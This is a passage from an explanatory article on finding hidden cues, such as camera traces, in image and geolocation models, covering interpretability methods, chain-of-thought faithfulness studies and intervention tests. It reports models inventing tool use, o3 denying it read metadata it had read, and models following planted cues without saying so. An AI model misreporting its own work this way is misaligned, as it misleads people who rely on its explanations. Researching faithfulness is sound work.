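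Two other kinds of explanation did little better. In a *concept test*, an analyst collects pictures that share a property and measures how strongly a class score responds to it. These tests revealed the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but detected blur poorly even when they tested for it. The other method ranks the training pictures by their influence on an answer, which helps only if the analyst starts from a picture that contains the cue. With both methods, an analyst has to suspect the right cue first. The researchers also tried a program that proposes concepts by cutting pictures into segments. It isolated the tag in only a quarter of the examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

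Finally, 200 people judged a dog-breed classifier, rating from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend it. About half had trained a machine learning model before. Some participants received a warning about possible spurious cues and others did not:

| Median rating of the faulty classifier | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution maps | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |
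| Concept tests | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people a little more cautious, but only the group given both a warning and concept tests rejected the classifier. Attribution maps had worked much better in the husky experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, where the cue was snow. Unlike a camera trace, snow is visible, has a definite place in the photo and is familiar enough to name.

Some researchers are more optimistic about these methods. The subtitle of *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies directly to Adebayo and colleagues that some explanations "may be effective" for detecting unknown spurious correlations. Maps have also helped researchers find incidental cues in practice. In *An investigation into the causes of race bias* (2024), networks predicted race from MRI scans of the heart. The maps highlighted mainly areas outside the heart, such as fat under the skin, and half the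 time they highlighted image artefacts. Accuracy stayed high when the researchers removed the heart from the scans, but fell when they cropped the scans tightly around the heart.

Small changes in the scanning procedure over the years may have caused some of the artefacts. An incidental cue from the equipment can therefore show up on a map if it has a definite location in the image. The method is much less promising for a texture or blur that covers the whole frame.

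### Small contributions

Changing a cue and watching the model's confidence can also give a false impression. In the worked example of Northland and Southland, a reading of "brand A" multiplied the odds for Northland by 1.75. The effect on the probability depends on how strong the other evidence is, which the table assumes to be independent of the brand within each country:

| Other evidence (Northland to Southland) | Northland's probability without the brand (%) | With an "A" reading (%) |
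|---|---|---|
| 99 to 1 | 99.0 | 99.4 |
| 9 to 1 | 90.0 | 94.0 |
| 1 to 1 | 50.0 | 63.6 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 40.0 | 53.8 |
| 1 to 9 | 10.0 | 16.3 |

If a photo shows a Northland road sign, the brand adds less than half a percentage point, and an analyst would reasonably ignore it, but when the other evidence is tied, the brand decides the answer. An "A" reading changes the best guess only if the other evidence favours Southland by less than 1.75 to 1, so an analyst who tries a few ordinary photos could easily miss every case where the brand matters.

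A cue like this also has little effect on overall accuracy. Suppose 250 of 5,000 test photos are ties. Guessing would get 125 of them right, and the brand reading, which is right 62% of the time, would get 155. Those 30 extra photos would raise accuracy on the whole test by 0.6 percentage points.

Small cues can still matter together. Ten independent cues of this strength would give odds of 269 to 1, or a probability of 99.6%. Removing any one of them would leave odds of 154 to 1, or 99.4%, so an analyst who tested them one by one might conclude that none of them mattered. Removing all ten would reduce the model to guessing. Ten traces of the same phone wouldn't combine this way because they aren't independent, but a photo may contain many weak cues from different sources.

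An analyst can avoid part of this problem by measuring the change in log odds instead of the change in probability. An "A" reading adds 0.56 to the natural log of the odds in every row of the table. Before a classifier produces probabilities, it normally computes scores whose differences are log odds, so the effect is as easy to measure in a photo with a road sign as in a tied case. A real network may not combine evidence by simple addition, and the analyst still has to know which cue to change.

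Not all incidental cues are weak. For example, when DeGrave and colleagues swapped the side markers between X-rays, their network's output changed enormously. Camera brand is plausibly a weak cue to where a photo was taken, because brands probably differ only modestly between countries and most photos contain better evidence.

### A middle step without a label

A geolocation model has outputs for places but not for camera brands. If it computes the brand at all, it does so in its hidden layers, where the values are unlabeled.

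A brand may not correspond to any single unit. Networks can represent more properties than they have units, an arrangement that researchers refer to as *superposition*. Each property has its own direction, a particular pattern of activity across many units, and the layer's total activity is approximately

*h* = *a*₁**d**₁ + *a*₂**d**₂ + *a*₃**d**₃ + …

where **d**ᵢ is the direction for property *i* and *a*ᵢ is how strongly that property is present. For example, two units can represent three properties with directions 120 degrees apart. If only one property is present, the network can recover it by measuring the activity along each direction. It gets 1 for the right property and −0.5 for each of the others, and can discard the negative values. If several are present, they interfere with one another. The arrangement works well when most properties are absent from most pictures, and a layer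 with hundreds of units has room for a very large number of directions that barely overlap.

If many units each carry a little information about the camera brand, an analyst who examines them one at a time could fail to recognise the brand in any of them. Individual units may also respond to several unrelated things.

A network trained on photos and locations could learn P(country | blur) directly, without summing over phone brands as the rule for a chain does. The chain from blur to brand to country would then exist only in the data, through the phones that people own. An analyst who searched the network for a "brand" unit would find nothing, even though the blur affected the answer.

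Researchers have found units for the other end of the chain. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined individual units of a CLIP model by finding the pictures and words that activated each one most. Some units responded to an idea in several forms. One responded to photos of spiders, a picture of the word "spider" and drawings of Spider-Man, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*. Others, called *region neurons*, responded to content associated with a geographic region.

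*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* reports that, in a sample of 50 units from one layer, the researchers judged 76% to be interpretable, 18% to mix several interpretable meanings and 6% to be uninterpretable so far. Region neurons show that CLIP represents places, but not which cues produce those representations. A unit could respond to a region's architecture, its script and a trace common in photos from there, and the first two would dominate any list of the pictures that activate it most. Soon afterwards, *CLIP enrichment circuits* described an attempt to follow the connections between late units in a smaller CLIP model, to work out a small part of how it identifies pictures.

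More recent work tries to undo superposition with a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activity from a long list of directions while using only a few at a time. Each direction, or feature, ideally stands for one property. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly trained these autoencoders on the part of CLIP that processes images. It also describes a 2025 study that trained them on the embeddings shared by images and text, and found that most features responded only to images or only to text. An analyst can't find the meaning of an image-only feature by looking for words that activate it.

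Analysts usually name a feature by looking at the pictures that activate it most. This works for a feature that responds to dogs, but the pictures for a feature that responds to one company's noise reduction might show a beach, a birthday cake and a car park, and an analyst would probably label it uninterpretable. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) reports a similar problem with another technique, which generates a picture that strongly activates a chosen unit. The pictures generated for networks that classified chest X-rays by sex or by medical finding were much more abstract than those for networks trained on ordinary photos, and gave little idea of what the networks were using.

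*Beyond Semantics* (2026) proposes sorting CLIP's features by *information scope* rather than by meaning, and introduces a score for how much a feature depends on context. A measure like this might help analysts find features that respond to a property of the whole picture, even if nobody can name the property.

Finding a chain also requires the connections between features. For this, researchers use *transcoders*, which imitate what a layer does to its input instead of rebuilding its activity. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the effect of one feature on a later one is

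*A* = *a* · *w*

where *a* is the activity of the earlier feature and *w* is the strength of the connection for that input. The researchers compute these effects for a given prompt, delete the connections whose effects are negligible, and have human experts work out the circuit from the rest.

Either of the last two steps could remove a camera trace from the analysis. Its connections may fall below the threshold if each cue adds little, and the experts may not recognise a feature with no visible meaning. The method in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) discards weak features earlier, because each transcoder keeps only its 1,024 most active features. These methods could in principle follow a chain through its middle step, but nobody appears to have followed one from a camera trace through a brand to a country.

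An analyst who already suspects the brand can use a much simpler method, a linear probe like the one Ramos and colleagues used to recover the camera's maker. The probe supplies the missing label, even if the information is spread across hundreds of units. The missing label therefore mainly makes it harder to find variables that nobody has thought of. However, a probe could succeed even if the network never computed the brand as a step towards guessing the country.

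### Whether errors reveal the cue

Analysts can often find a cue by studying the model's errors, because a cue with a real effect will sometimes mislead the model. For example, the pneumonia classifier's failure at new hospitals drew attention to its reliance on which hospital an image came from.

Errors can also reveal a cue within a single test set if the analyst sorts the pictures into the right groups. MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* describes a 2024 study of networks that diagnose disease from X-rays. The networks that best predicted patients' demographics also had the largest accuracy gaps between groups, which suggests that they used demographic cues in their diagnoses. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports a similar pattern in a chest X-ray model, which missed disease more often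 in women, younger patients and Black patients. The gaps were larger than those for radiologists, and the model's representations contained more information about race than radiologists could read from the X-rays.

For a chain of cues, the right groups may be hard to find. In the worked example, a model that uses only the brand reading has very uneven errors, but most ways of sorting the photos hide this:

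| How the analyst sorts the photos | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All photos together | 62% |
| By country | Northland 56%, Southland 68% |
| By brand | Brand A 65%, other brands 60% |
| By country and brand | 80% for two groups, 20% for the other two |

Even an analyst who knew each phone's brand would see only a five-point difference after sorting errors by brand alone. The pattern becomes obvious only after sorting by both brand and country. Patients' records often list race and sex, but photos may have lost their camera data, and few people would think to sort errors by phone.

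Analysts may also miss the errors because they are too rare or look too ordinary. If the model has other evidence, a weak cue changes its answer only when the leading answers are nearly tied. Those photos are difficult anyway, so a wrong guess about a beach looks like an ordinary mistake even if a camera cue caused it.

Analysts can't find a cue from a model's errors if the cue works equally well on the test pictures, even when those pictures come from somewhere else. The networks that Gichoya and colleagues trained recognised race nearly as well at other hospitals as at the ones that supplied their training images, so there was no large drop in accuracy to lead anyone to the cue. Likewise, if camera brands differ between countries, a geolocation model could use them correctly on photos from any supplier. The cue would improve the model's score, and only a test that changed the camera would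 show that the model was using it.

A difference in errors between groups also doesn't prove that a particular cue caused it. According to Sutariya and Petersen, differences in diagnosis between racial groups tend to disappear once researchers account for age, sex and the mix of diseases. In their own experiment, the average difference in AUC between groups was 0.033 on X-rays from the training hospital and 0.078 on X-rays from elsewhere. Cropping the X-rays to the lungs reduced the second figure to 0.068 and made race slightly harder to predict from the X-rays from elsewhere, with almost no loss in diagnostic accuracy. These results are consistent with the network having made some use of race, but cropping also removes everything else around the lungs, so the smaller difference could have another cause.

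## What a model's written reasoning says about its cues

Specialised geolocation models such as PIGEON return only a place, but vision-language models can also explain their guesses. Many write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. If this text listed the cues that affected the answer, an analyst could read it to find out whether the model had used a camera trace. Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it reflects what actually produced the answer, and *plausible* if it only sounds convincing.

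### Two trials of o3

OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, was a reasoning model that could crop and enlarge parts of a photo while it worked. In *Watching o3 guess a photo’s location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes giving it a photo he had taken at a bar in El Granada, a small town in California. The photo showed a house, a bit of road and some hills, with no obvious landmark.

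o3 worked for almost seven minutes and made 25 crops. Its answer listed a Californian number plate, poppies and an olive tree, pastel cottages and green coastal hills. It guessed Cambria, about 200 miles away, and gave "Half Moon Bay–El Granada" as its next choice, which was right.

Everything on that list is in the scene, but o3 had other information too. Willison had switched off ChatGPT's memory to keep o3 from using his earlier conversations, but he later discovered that it still received his rough location, Half Moon Bay. The second guess contains that name, so the location may have contributed, although the answer didn't mention receiving it. Willison was confident that o3 had not read the photo's metadata, which can include GPS coordinates, because then it would not have put Cambria first. He also got convincing answers when he used screenshots, which contained no coordinates, of photos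 from Madagascar and Buenos Aires. o3 could evidently locate photos from their pixels, but these tests don't show what it used for El Granada.

The writer Scott Alexander (2025) took more precautions in *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*. He used one Street View picture and several unpublished photos of his own, saved them as screenshots to remove the metadata, and mirrored them to make matching harder. Using a prompt by the journalist Kelsey Piper, he told o3 to work from the pixels and to write down observations before interpreting them.

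| Picture | True location | o3's best guess |
|---|---|---|
| Featureless plain | Texas–New Mexico border | Right region, about 110 miles off |
| Rocks and an invented flag | Near Gorak Shep, Nepal | Near Gorak Shep, Nepal |
| Student's room | Sonoma State University, California | Ohio State University |
| Close-up of a lawn | Michigan | Pacific Northwest |
| Brown river water | The Mekong in Thailand | The Ganges (the Mekong came fourth) |
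| House | Michigan | Minnesota |

The explanations were less impressive than the best guesses. Alexander thought o3 had settled on the right plain too quickly, on evidence that would also fit other plains. Piper had earlier given o3 a photo of a beach, and it named the exact beach. Its explanation cited the colour and grain of the sand, but a match with "many California state-park beaches" can't explain why o3 chose that one.

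*Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr* reports that a reader who tried ten photos found o3 most accurate at tourist destinations. This suggests that the model may favour places that people often photograph, an influence its explanations left out when they discussed plants and rocks. Tourist sites may also be easier to identify because they look more distinctive.

In one case, o3 did cite a camera trace, though to estimate when a photo was taken rather than where. It dated the photo of the student's room to about 2000–2007, and Alexander had taken it around 2005. As evidence, o3 cited the laptop and clutter, as well as the graininess, low resolution and colour noise, which suggested an early phone or webcam. Nobody checked whether a cleaned-up copy would have changed the answer.

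### Explanations from newer models

Talreja, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *GeoRC*, compared models' explanations with those of three top GeoGuessr players, including the 2025 world champion. The players wrote 800 explanations for 500 scenes. A language model scored other explanations from 0 to 100 on how closely they agreed with the players'. An explanation scores higher if it makes the points an expert made and doesn't add others.

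| Source of the explanation | Right country (%) | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 90.0–97.3 | 56.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.4 | 40.2 |
| GPT-5 | 88.4 | 42.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 77.8 | 43.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.4 | 29.1 |
| Language model told the place but shown no picture | – | 18.1 |

The accuracy of a model's guesses was only loosely related to the quality of its explanations. GPT-4.1 had the highest agreement of any model, although it named the right country much less often than Gemini 3 Pro. Talreja and colleagues found that low-scoring explanations often contained a hasty conclusion followed by reasons for it.

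However, agreement with experts doesn't show that an explanation reflects how the model made its guess. A model could repeat an expert's reasons after using quite different cues, or lose points for accurately naming a cue it used that no expert had thought of. *Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) has the same limitation. It describes "right-answer-wrong-logic" cases and tries to reduce them by giving a model a library of geographical skills. The model's explanations then covered more of the experts' points, but those points may not have produced its guesses.

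The experts did sometimes mention camera traces in their explanations, such as camera quality and the Street View car. A player also told Willison (2025) that software had badly joined images from Senegal, Montenegro and Albania, leaving large rifts in the sky. So people can describe some of these traces once they have learned to look for them.

Models' guesses have continued to improve. In one set of results, *GeoGuesser Bench* (2026), which lets a model move through street scenes, lists scores of 4,937 for Claude Fable 5 and 4,986.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A perfect GeoGuessr score is 5,000. The benchmark still records errors, such as a model recognising a landmark that isn't there.

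Some explanations describe work the model never did. In its discussion of hallucination, the *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) says that about 75% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning on location questions mentions a web search. Talreja and colleagues list false claims of tool use among the main errors, and Piper's prompt warned o3 that it tended to imagine it had checked satellite images.

### How to test an explanation

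To test faithfulness, researchers change something whose effect they can measure:

1. Ask a question about a picture and record the answer.
2. Add or alter one cue, without changing the question or the right answer.
3. See whether the answer moves in the direction of the cue.
4. If it does, see whether the explanation mentions the cue.

The third step matters because leaving out a cue is a fault only if the cue affected the model's answer. If a model located a photo from a legible road sign alone, its explanation could be honest without mentioning the camera's brand.

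*o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player* (Willison, 2025) describes an informal test of this kind by the GeoGuessr player Sam Patterson. Patterson put false GPS coordinates into a photo's metadata and reminded o3 to read them. o3's explanation identified the coordinates as Bangkok and described the scene as Andean-looking, and its answer rejected the coordinates.

### Cues in the text and cues in the picture

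In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) made the first systematic comparison for vision-language models. They made two versions of each of 100 questions about which of two boxed objects in a photo was closer to the camera. A cue pointed to the right answer in one version and to the wrong answer in the other. They measured the cue's effect as the difference in accuracy between the versions.

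| Cues in the text | Cues in the picture |
|---|---|
| A hint that names an answer | A similar hint written on the photo |
| Asterisks around one option | A thicker box around one object |
| The order of the options | Which object is on the left |

The researchers tested 12 models. When a cue had changed a model's answer, another model, GPT-4.1, classified the explanation by whether it relied on the cue, mentioned but discarded it, or left it out.

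Four of the twelve models, o4-mini, QVQ and two versions of Gemini 2.5, had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching right answers. They acknowledged cues much more often than the other eight, which almost never did, even when a cue strongly affected their answers. But the four mentioned cues in the picture less often than cues in the text, and they almost never mentioned the thickness of a box or the position of an object. o4-mini may have acknowledged cues more often than its measured rate suggests, because OpenAI provided only summaries of its reasoning.

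Explanations were also less likely to mention a cue that supported the right answer than one that opposed it. They would therefore tend to leave out a camera trace that helps a model name the right country.

Some explanations indirectly revealed the cue because they gave correct reasons for one object and then abruptly named the other. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that an analyst could treat such inconsistencies as a warning sign of a hidden influence, but the inconsistencies were less common when the cue was in the picture.

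The researchers also tested two correlations they had not planted for the experiment. In Waterbirds, a set of bird photos, the background may or may not match the kind of bird. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, blond hair is more common among women.

| Measure | Waterbirds: background | CelebA: gender |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost when the cue misled (points) | 7 to 64 | −4 to 10 |
| Explanations that relied on the cue (%) | 41 to 94 | 0 to 1 |

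Balasubramanian and colleagues think that models acknowledge a cue when using it seems reasonable. A bird's surroundings are a sensible clue to its species, but a person's gender is a poor reason to call their hair blond. They haven't tested this explanation, and part of the difference has a simpler one: gender affected the answers less, so the models had less to acknowledge. This can't explain the whole difference, because Qwen2.5-VL-72B lost 10 points when gender was misleading. Gender therefore probably changed at least 5% of its answers, yet its recorded rate of acknowledgement was zero.

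A camera's brand would seem an even odder reason for naming a country, and it is much harder to see than a person's gender. If the pattern holds, explanations will rarely mention the brand.

### More disclosure, more errors

An explanation that mentions a cue may still follow it. Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, asked models for the colour of a polygon and planted marks in the picture that endorsed a wrong answer. In some trials they added a misleading sentence that endorsed the same answer. They compared the two set-ups on 50 scenes that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had answered correctly without any cue:

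| Planted cues | Answers that followed the cues | Of these, answers that mentioned no cue |
|---|---|---|
| Marks in the picture | 44 | 40 |
| Marks and a sentence | 49 | 6 |

The number of silent errors is

silent errors = errors × (1 − share of errors that mention a cue)

and it can fall because the model makes fewer errors or because it mentions more cues. An analyst who counted only silent errors would have seen a large improvement here, although the model made more mistakes.

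Most of the added disclosure was about the sentence. Of the 49 explanations for wrong answers, 35 mentioned only the sentence and eight mentioned the marks, so an explanation can mention one influence and still leave out another.

Smaller runs tested 2026 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with both cues present. On the polygons, gemini-3.5-flash-lite followed the cues in 20 of 42 cases and mentioned a cue in all 20. claude-haiku-5-5 followed them in 15 of 36 cases and left them unmentioned in two of those, while gpt-6-luna followed them in 12 of 34 and left them unmentioned in six. On questions about artistic style and visual similarity, gpt-6-luna followed the cues in 19 of 22 cases and never mentioned one. These samples are too small to rank the models, but they show that some newer models still follow cues without mentioning them.

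Menzat, Süss and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models*, removed real objects instead of planting hints. From about 3,400 original pictures, they made about 5,300 pairs, each consisting of an original and a copy from which an editing program had removed one object. For eight open models, the researchers measured how far the probabilities of the possible answers shifted,

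shift = ½ Σ |*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ|

where *p*ₖ and *q*ₖ are the probabilities of answer *k* before and after the edit. They then correlated the shift with whether the explanation mentioned the object. For reasoning written before the answer, the average correlation was 0.20 on one set of questions and 0.13 on the other. For explanations written after the answer it was 0.30 and 0.26. All of these are weak, and reasoning first made the text a poorer guide to the evidence.

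The researchers had the program redraw 500 pictures without removing anything, to check that the editing itself wasn't responsible. Redrawing shifted the probabilities much less than removal did, but it still changed the preferred answer of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, in 3.6% of cases when the model answered first and 8.0% when it reasoned first. Some of these changes may come from small alterations to the scene. Others may be responses to incidental cues in the redrawn pixels, in which case an explanation would have no missing object to mention.

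### Stated, omitted or constructed

Suppose that two cameras photograph the same scene and a model places the two photos in different countries. There are three possibilities for its explanation:

- It *states* the trace, for instance by saying that the noise suggests a certain phone.
- It *omits* the trace and lists only the plants and road markings, which also contributed to the guess.
- It is *constructed* afterwards, and the plants and road markings had no effect on the guess.

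An explanation that omits a cue can have the same wording as one with invented reasons, so an analyst has to test the clues it lists. If removing the plants and markings changes the guess, they contributed and the explanation was incomplete. If the guess stays the same, the reasons were probably invented, though the model may also have other clues strong enough to replace them. An explanation that mentions grain or sharpness needs testing too, because the model may not have used either.

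o3 showed how easily a model can construct reasons. When Alexander told it that the house was in Michigan and not Minnesota, it replied that in hindsight it should have known. If a model can justify either answer from the same picture, its justification is little evidence of how it reached one of them.

When a model's reasoning omits a trace, the model may have been unable to name it. Rahimiakbar and colleagues note that their results can't distinguish a mark the model failed to perceive from one it perceived but didn't report. For a camera trace, an analyst could show the model pairs of photos of the same scene and ask which one came from a given brand of camera. If the model usually answers correctly, it can put the trace into words, and omitting it elsewhere is a failure to report. If the model does no better than chance, but a linear probe recovers the brand from its image encoder, then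 the information is present in a form the model can't express.

The difference matters because asking a model to disclose its cues can help only if the model can describe the trace. When Rahimiakbar and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B to state its evidence and acknowledge any cues, silent errors on 40 polygon scenes fell from six to none, while total errors stayed at 39. People also have difficulty describing some cues. The GeoGuessr expert Trevor Rainbolt said of one successful guess that he could "never explain" it, according to *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr*.

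Nobody appears to have run this full set of checks on a camera trace.

### When the answer depends on the steps

Written reasoning can still be useful evidence when a model needs the steps to reach its answer. o3 could read a photo's metadata only by running code, and that code appeared in the record of its reasoning. Willison mentions a user's report that o3 read the metadata and then denied doing so, but the record showed that it had.

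A stated reason can also hold up when tested. o3 had ranked the Mekong fourth among its guesses for the brown river, and its written reason was that dams had recently made the Mekong's water clearer. When Alexander told it in a new session that the photo was from 2008, it ranked the Mekong first, as expected if that reason had really affected the ranking. But this was a single rerun, and guesses can vary between runs even without new information.

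It is less clear whether models usually need written steps to locate a photo. The *FlagEval Findings Report* found that more reasoning brought only marginal gains on location questions for GPT-5 and several other models. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Image-Based Geolocation Using Large Vision-Language Models*, concluded that the models of the time relied more on knowledge of landmarks than on the kind of reasoning human players use. Their own system, which reasons in steps, did better, but they also trained it on location photos, so the steps may not be the reason it improved.

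Written reasoning can influence a model's answer. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) tested models that mix words with pieces of the image in their reasoning. Changing the words changed the answers considerably, while changing the visual parts made hardly any difference. Willison had similarly suspected that o3's 25 crops were partly for show.

But the influence of the words need not come from the argument in them. Rahimiakbar and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B different pieces of text to continue from, on 50 questions about recoloured objects with misleading cues:

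| Text supplied to the model | Right answers out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Its reasoning with the misleading cues | 3 |
| Its reasoning without the cues | 30 |
| Only its answer without the cues | 38 |
| Its reasoning without the cues, with the answer edited out | 1 |

The answer alone helped more than the reasoning, which was nearly useless without the answer. After editing, the reasoning was mostly generic remarks, so a more informative argument might have helped more.

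A model's use of camera traces is hard to detect from its written reasoning. The encoder passes a trace on with the rest of the picture before the model writes anything, so the trace can change the model's guess without a step that has to be written down. An analyst reading the reasoning is much more likely to catch a model using the file's metadata than using lens blur in the photo.

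## Tests that expose a hidden cue

Attribution maps and written reasoning don't reliably reveal a camera trace, so an analyst has to change the picture or the data and measure how the model's answer changes. If the analyst already suspects a cue, an intervention test can check whether the model uses it. If not, a *discovery test*, which searches a model for unknown cues, may suggest one.

### What each intervention can establish

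| Test | What a clear effect shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Recompress, resample, blur or denoise the photo | The model responds to something that the edit changed | Whether that was a camera trace or fine detail in the scene |
| Photograph one scene with two cameras | The choice of camera affects the answer | Which trace was responsible, and whether other cameras of the same brand have the same effect |
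| Test on photos in which device and label are unrelated | The model relied on the device, or on something that went with it in training | Which trace it used |

Edits are the easiest test to run because they work on photos the analyst already has. But an edit with no effect proves little, since the trace may survive the edit or the model may use another cue instead. Jackson and colleagues had to remove several cues in turn before they could narrow down how their networks recognised phones.

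A test's sensitivity also depends on what it measures. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026) describes 22 edits. Seven each remove one band of spatial frequencies, from coarse shading to fine detail, and the other 15 apply shuffling, blurring or colour change at five strengths each. Many studies count the answers that become wrong after such an edit, but this paper compares all the output probabilities before and after, which can reveal an effect too small to change the answer.

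Ramos and colleagues avoided editing images in their retrieval test by photographing the same scene twice. Unlinking device and label requires a collection in which the two vary independently. For geolocation, that could mean equal numbers of Apple and Samsung photos from every country. A model that had relied on the brand should then become less accurate, though only slightly if the cue was weak.

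### When a side effect looks like the cue

Denoising a photo removes sensor noise, but it also smooths grass, gravel and distant leaves. If a geolocation model then changes its answer, the analyst can't tell whether the model was using the noise or those textures.

One remedy is a placebo, an edit that disturbs the picture about as much as the edit being tested but leaves the suspected cue alone. Alavi's program in *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) proposes cues from a model's mistakes, edits photos to change each cue and checks whether the model's score moves. When the program compared each edit with minor pixel changes, it wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 placebos, such as swapping one background for another of the same type. Using placebos as the comparison instead eliminated the false confirmations and kept the genuine ones from the first round.

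The original comparison failed because the program had picked photos on which the model was unusually confident or unusually unsure. Almost any large edit changes scores that extreme. An analyst who picks the most striking photos for a test of camera traces would have the same problem.

A second group of photos can serve a similar purpose. Suppose denoising lowers the log odds for Northland by 0.8 in photos from brand A phones and by 0.5 in photos of the same scenes from other phones. The 0.5 is the filter's effect on any photo, so only the remaining 0.3 could be due to brand A's traces.

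Analysts also need to check that an edit worked. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) discard edited photos if the cue remains, other content has changed substantially or the edit has left conspicuous artefacts. Nobody can see whether a camera trace has gone, but a classifier trained to identify the camera could detect any that remains. If the classifier still identifies the phone after denoising, the edit has failed.

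Wang and Lu also replace the network's activity at the cue's location, one layer at a time, with the activity from a copy of the photo without the cue. This undoes most of the cue's effect in early layers but not in later ones, because by then the cue's influence has spread to other parts of the network. The method needs a mask that marks where the cue is. For a trace that covers the whole photo, the mask would cover everything, and the swap would reproduce the result for the cue-free copy.

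### Fake-image detectors that learned JPEG

The best-documented case of a whole-image cue in a dataset involves detectors of AI-generated images. In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) examined six collections used to train or test them. In all six, the generated pictures were PNG files, a format that loses no detail, while nearly all the real photos had been through JPEG compression. A detector could therefore do well by recognising compression.

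The researchers tested this on GenImage, which contains real photos from ImageNet and pictures from eight generators. They compressed the generated test pictures and ran detectors trained on the original files. Even at a JPEG quality of 95 out of 100, the detectors mistook many more of these pictures for real photos.

This result has two possible explanations. The detectors may have treated compression as a sign of a real photo, or compression may have destroyed the faint patterns that generators leave. To separate them, the researchers compressed real photos of faces that had been stored as PNG files, which contain no generator patterns to destroy. A detector trained on pictures from the generator Midjourney recognised 80.5% of the uncompressed photos as real. This rose to 94.8% at quality 95 and 100% at quality 60. Compression itself therefore made the detector more likely to answer "real",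 although the control doesn't show how much of the original drop this effect explains.

Image size was a second cue. Each generator produces pictures of one fixed size, ranging across generators from 128 by 128 to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, whereas real photos vary. The detectors resize every picture to 224 by 224, and the amount of resizing leaves a trace. Detectors did worse on real photos that were close in size to the generated pictures they had trained on. This is only a correlation, and large and small photos may also differ in content.

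The researchers then corrected the training data. They first gave all the pictures the same JPEG quality, 96. In a further experiment with three generators that produce pictures of 512 by 512 pixels, they also kept only real photos of about that size. Guessing would be right about half the time:

| Average accuracy across generators (%) | Original training data | Corrected training data |
|---|---|---|
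| Compression corrected, test at quality 95 | 53.9 | 67.2 |
| Compression corrected, test at quality 80 | 50.6 | 59.4 |
| Compression corrected, test at quality 60 | 50.6 | 55.1 |
| Compression and size corrected, ResNet50 | 71.7 | 82.7 |
| Compression and size corrected, Swin-T | 74.1 | 85.8 |

The gains of about 11 points came even though the number of training pictures fell from roughly 320,000 to 75,000. They are evidence that the two cues had kept the detectors from learning more general signs of a generated picture. Accuracy fell in some cases where the size cue had been helping. For example, detectors trained on Stable Diffusion pictures lost about 7 points on pictures from Wukong, a generator with the same picture size.

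Later researchers took these precautions in their tests. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) compresses GenImage's generated images to about the same quality as the real ones, and adds a test set in which no image, real or generated, has been JPEG-compressed. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) reports results separately for compressed and uncompressed real photos, because a detector trained and tested on the biased data could get a misleading score.

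Correcting for one cue can make another cause more errors. In an experiment by Alavi, a classifier learned to tell land birds from water birds in photos where both the background and a watermark usually matched the label. When he made it ignore the background, accuracy on photos with a misleading watermark fell from 97.3% to 93.5%, because a helpful background had previously outweighed the watermark in some of those photos. The classifier still improved on the hardest photos, where both cues were misleading. A developer who corrects for compression should therefore retest the effect of image size.

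### Searching for an unknown cue

Grommelt and colleagues could start from the file formats. When there is no such lead, one option is to look for patterns across many attribution maps. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used maps that divide a class score *f*(*x*) among the pixels,

Σ *R*ₚ = *f*(*x*)

where *R*ₚ is the share credited to pixel *p*. Their program groups photos whose maps look alike, and a person then examines a few examples from each group instead of thousands of maps.

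One program analysed an older type of classifier, built on Fisher vectors, which summarise the small patches in an image. The program found four groups of horse photos. The classifier relied on the horse and rider in one group, on hurdles and similar surroundings in another, and on a source tag in the other two. The tag was a line of text in the corner of about a fifth of the horse photos. Editing photos confirmed the finding. Cutting out the tag weakened the "horse" score considerably, and pasting it onto a photo of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". Cutting out the tag hardly affected a neural network trained for the same task.

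The program also found a cue that the researchers had missed when they looked through maps for all 20 classes. The neural network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding added at the edges of photos to make them square. For aeroplanes, this padding was usually plain blue. Changing the padding method strongly affected the output.

The tag and the padding each appear in a specific part of the picture, but a compression texture covers the whole frame. Its contribution would look much the same in every map, so the program would have little to sort by.

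Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, group a model's internal features to find hidden cues. The model's final layer scores a class by adding up a contribution from each feature. They use principal component analysis to find the combinations of contributions that vary most between training photos of that class. A person then looks at ten of these components per class, each shown with a generated picture and the five training photos that activate it most. For hummingbirds, one component responded to bird feeders.

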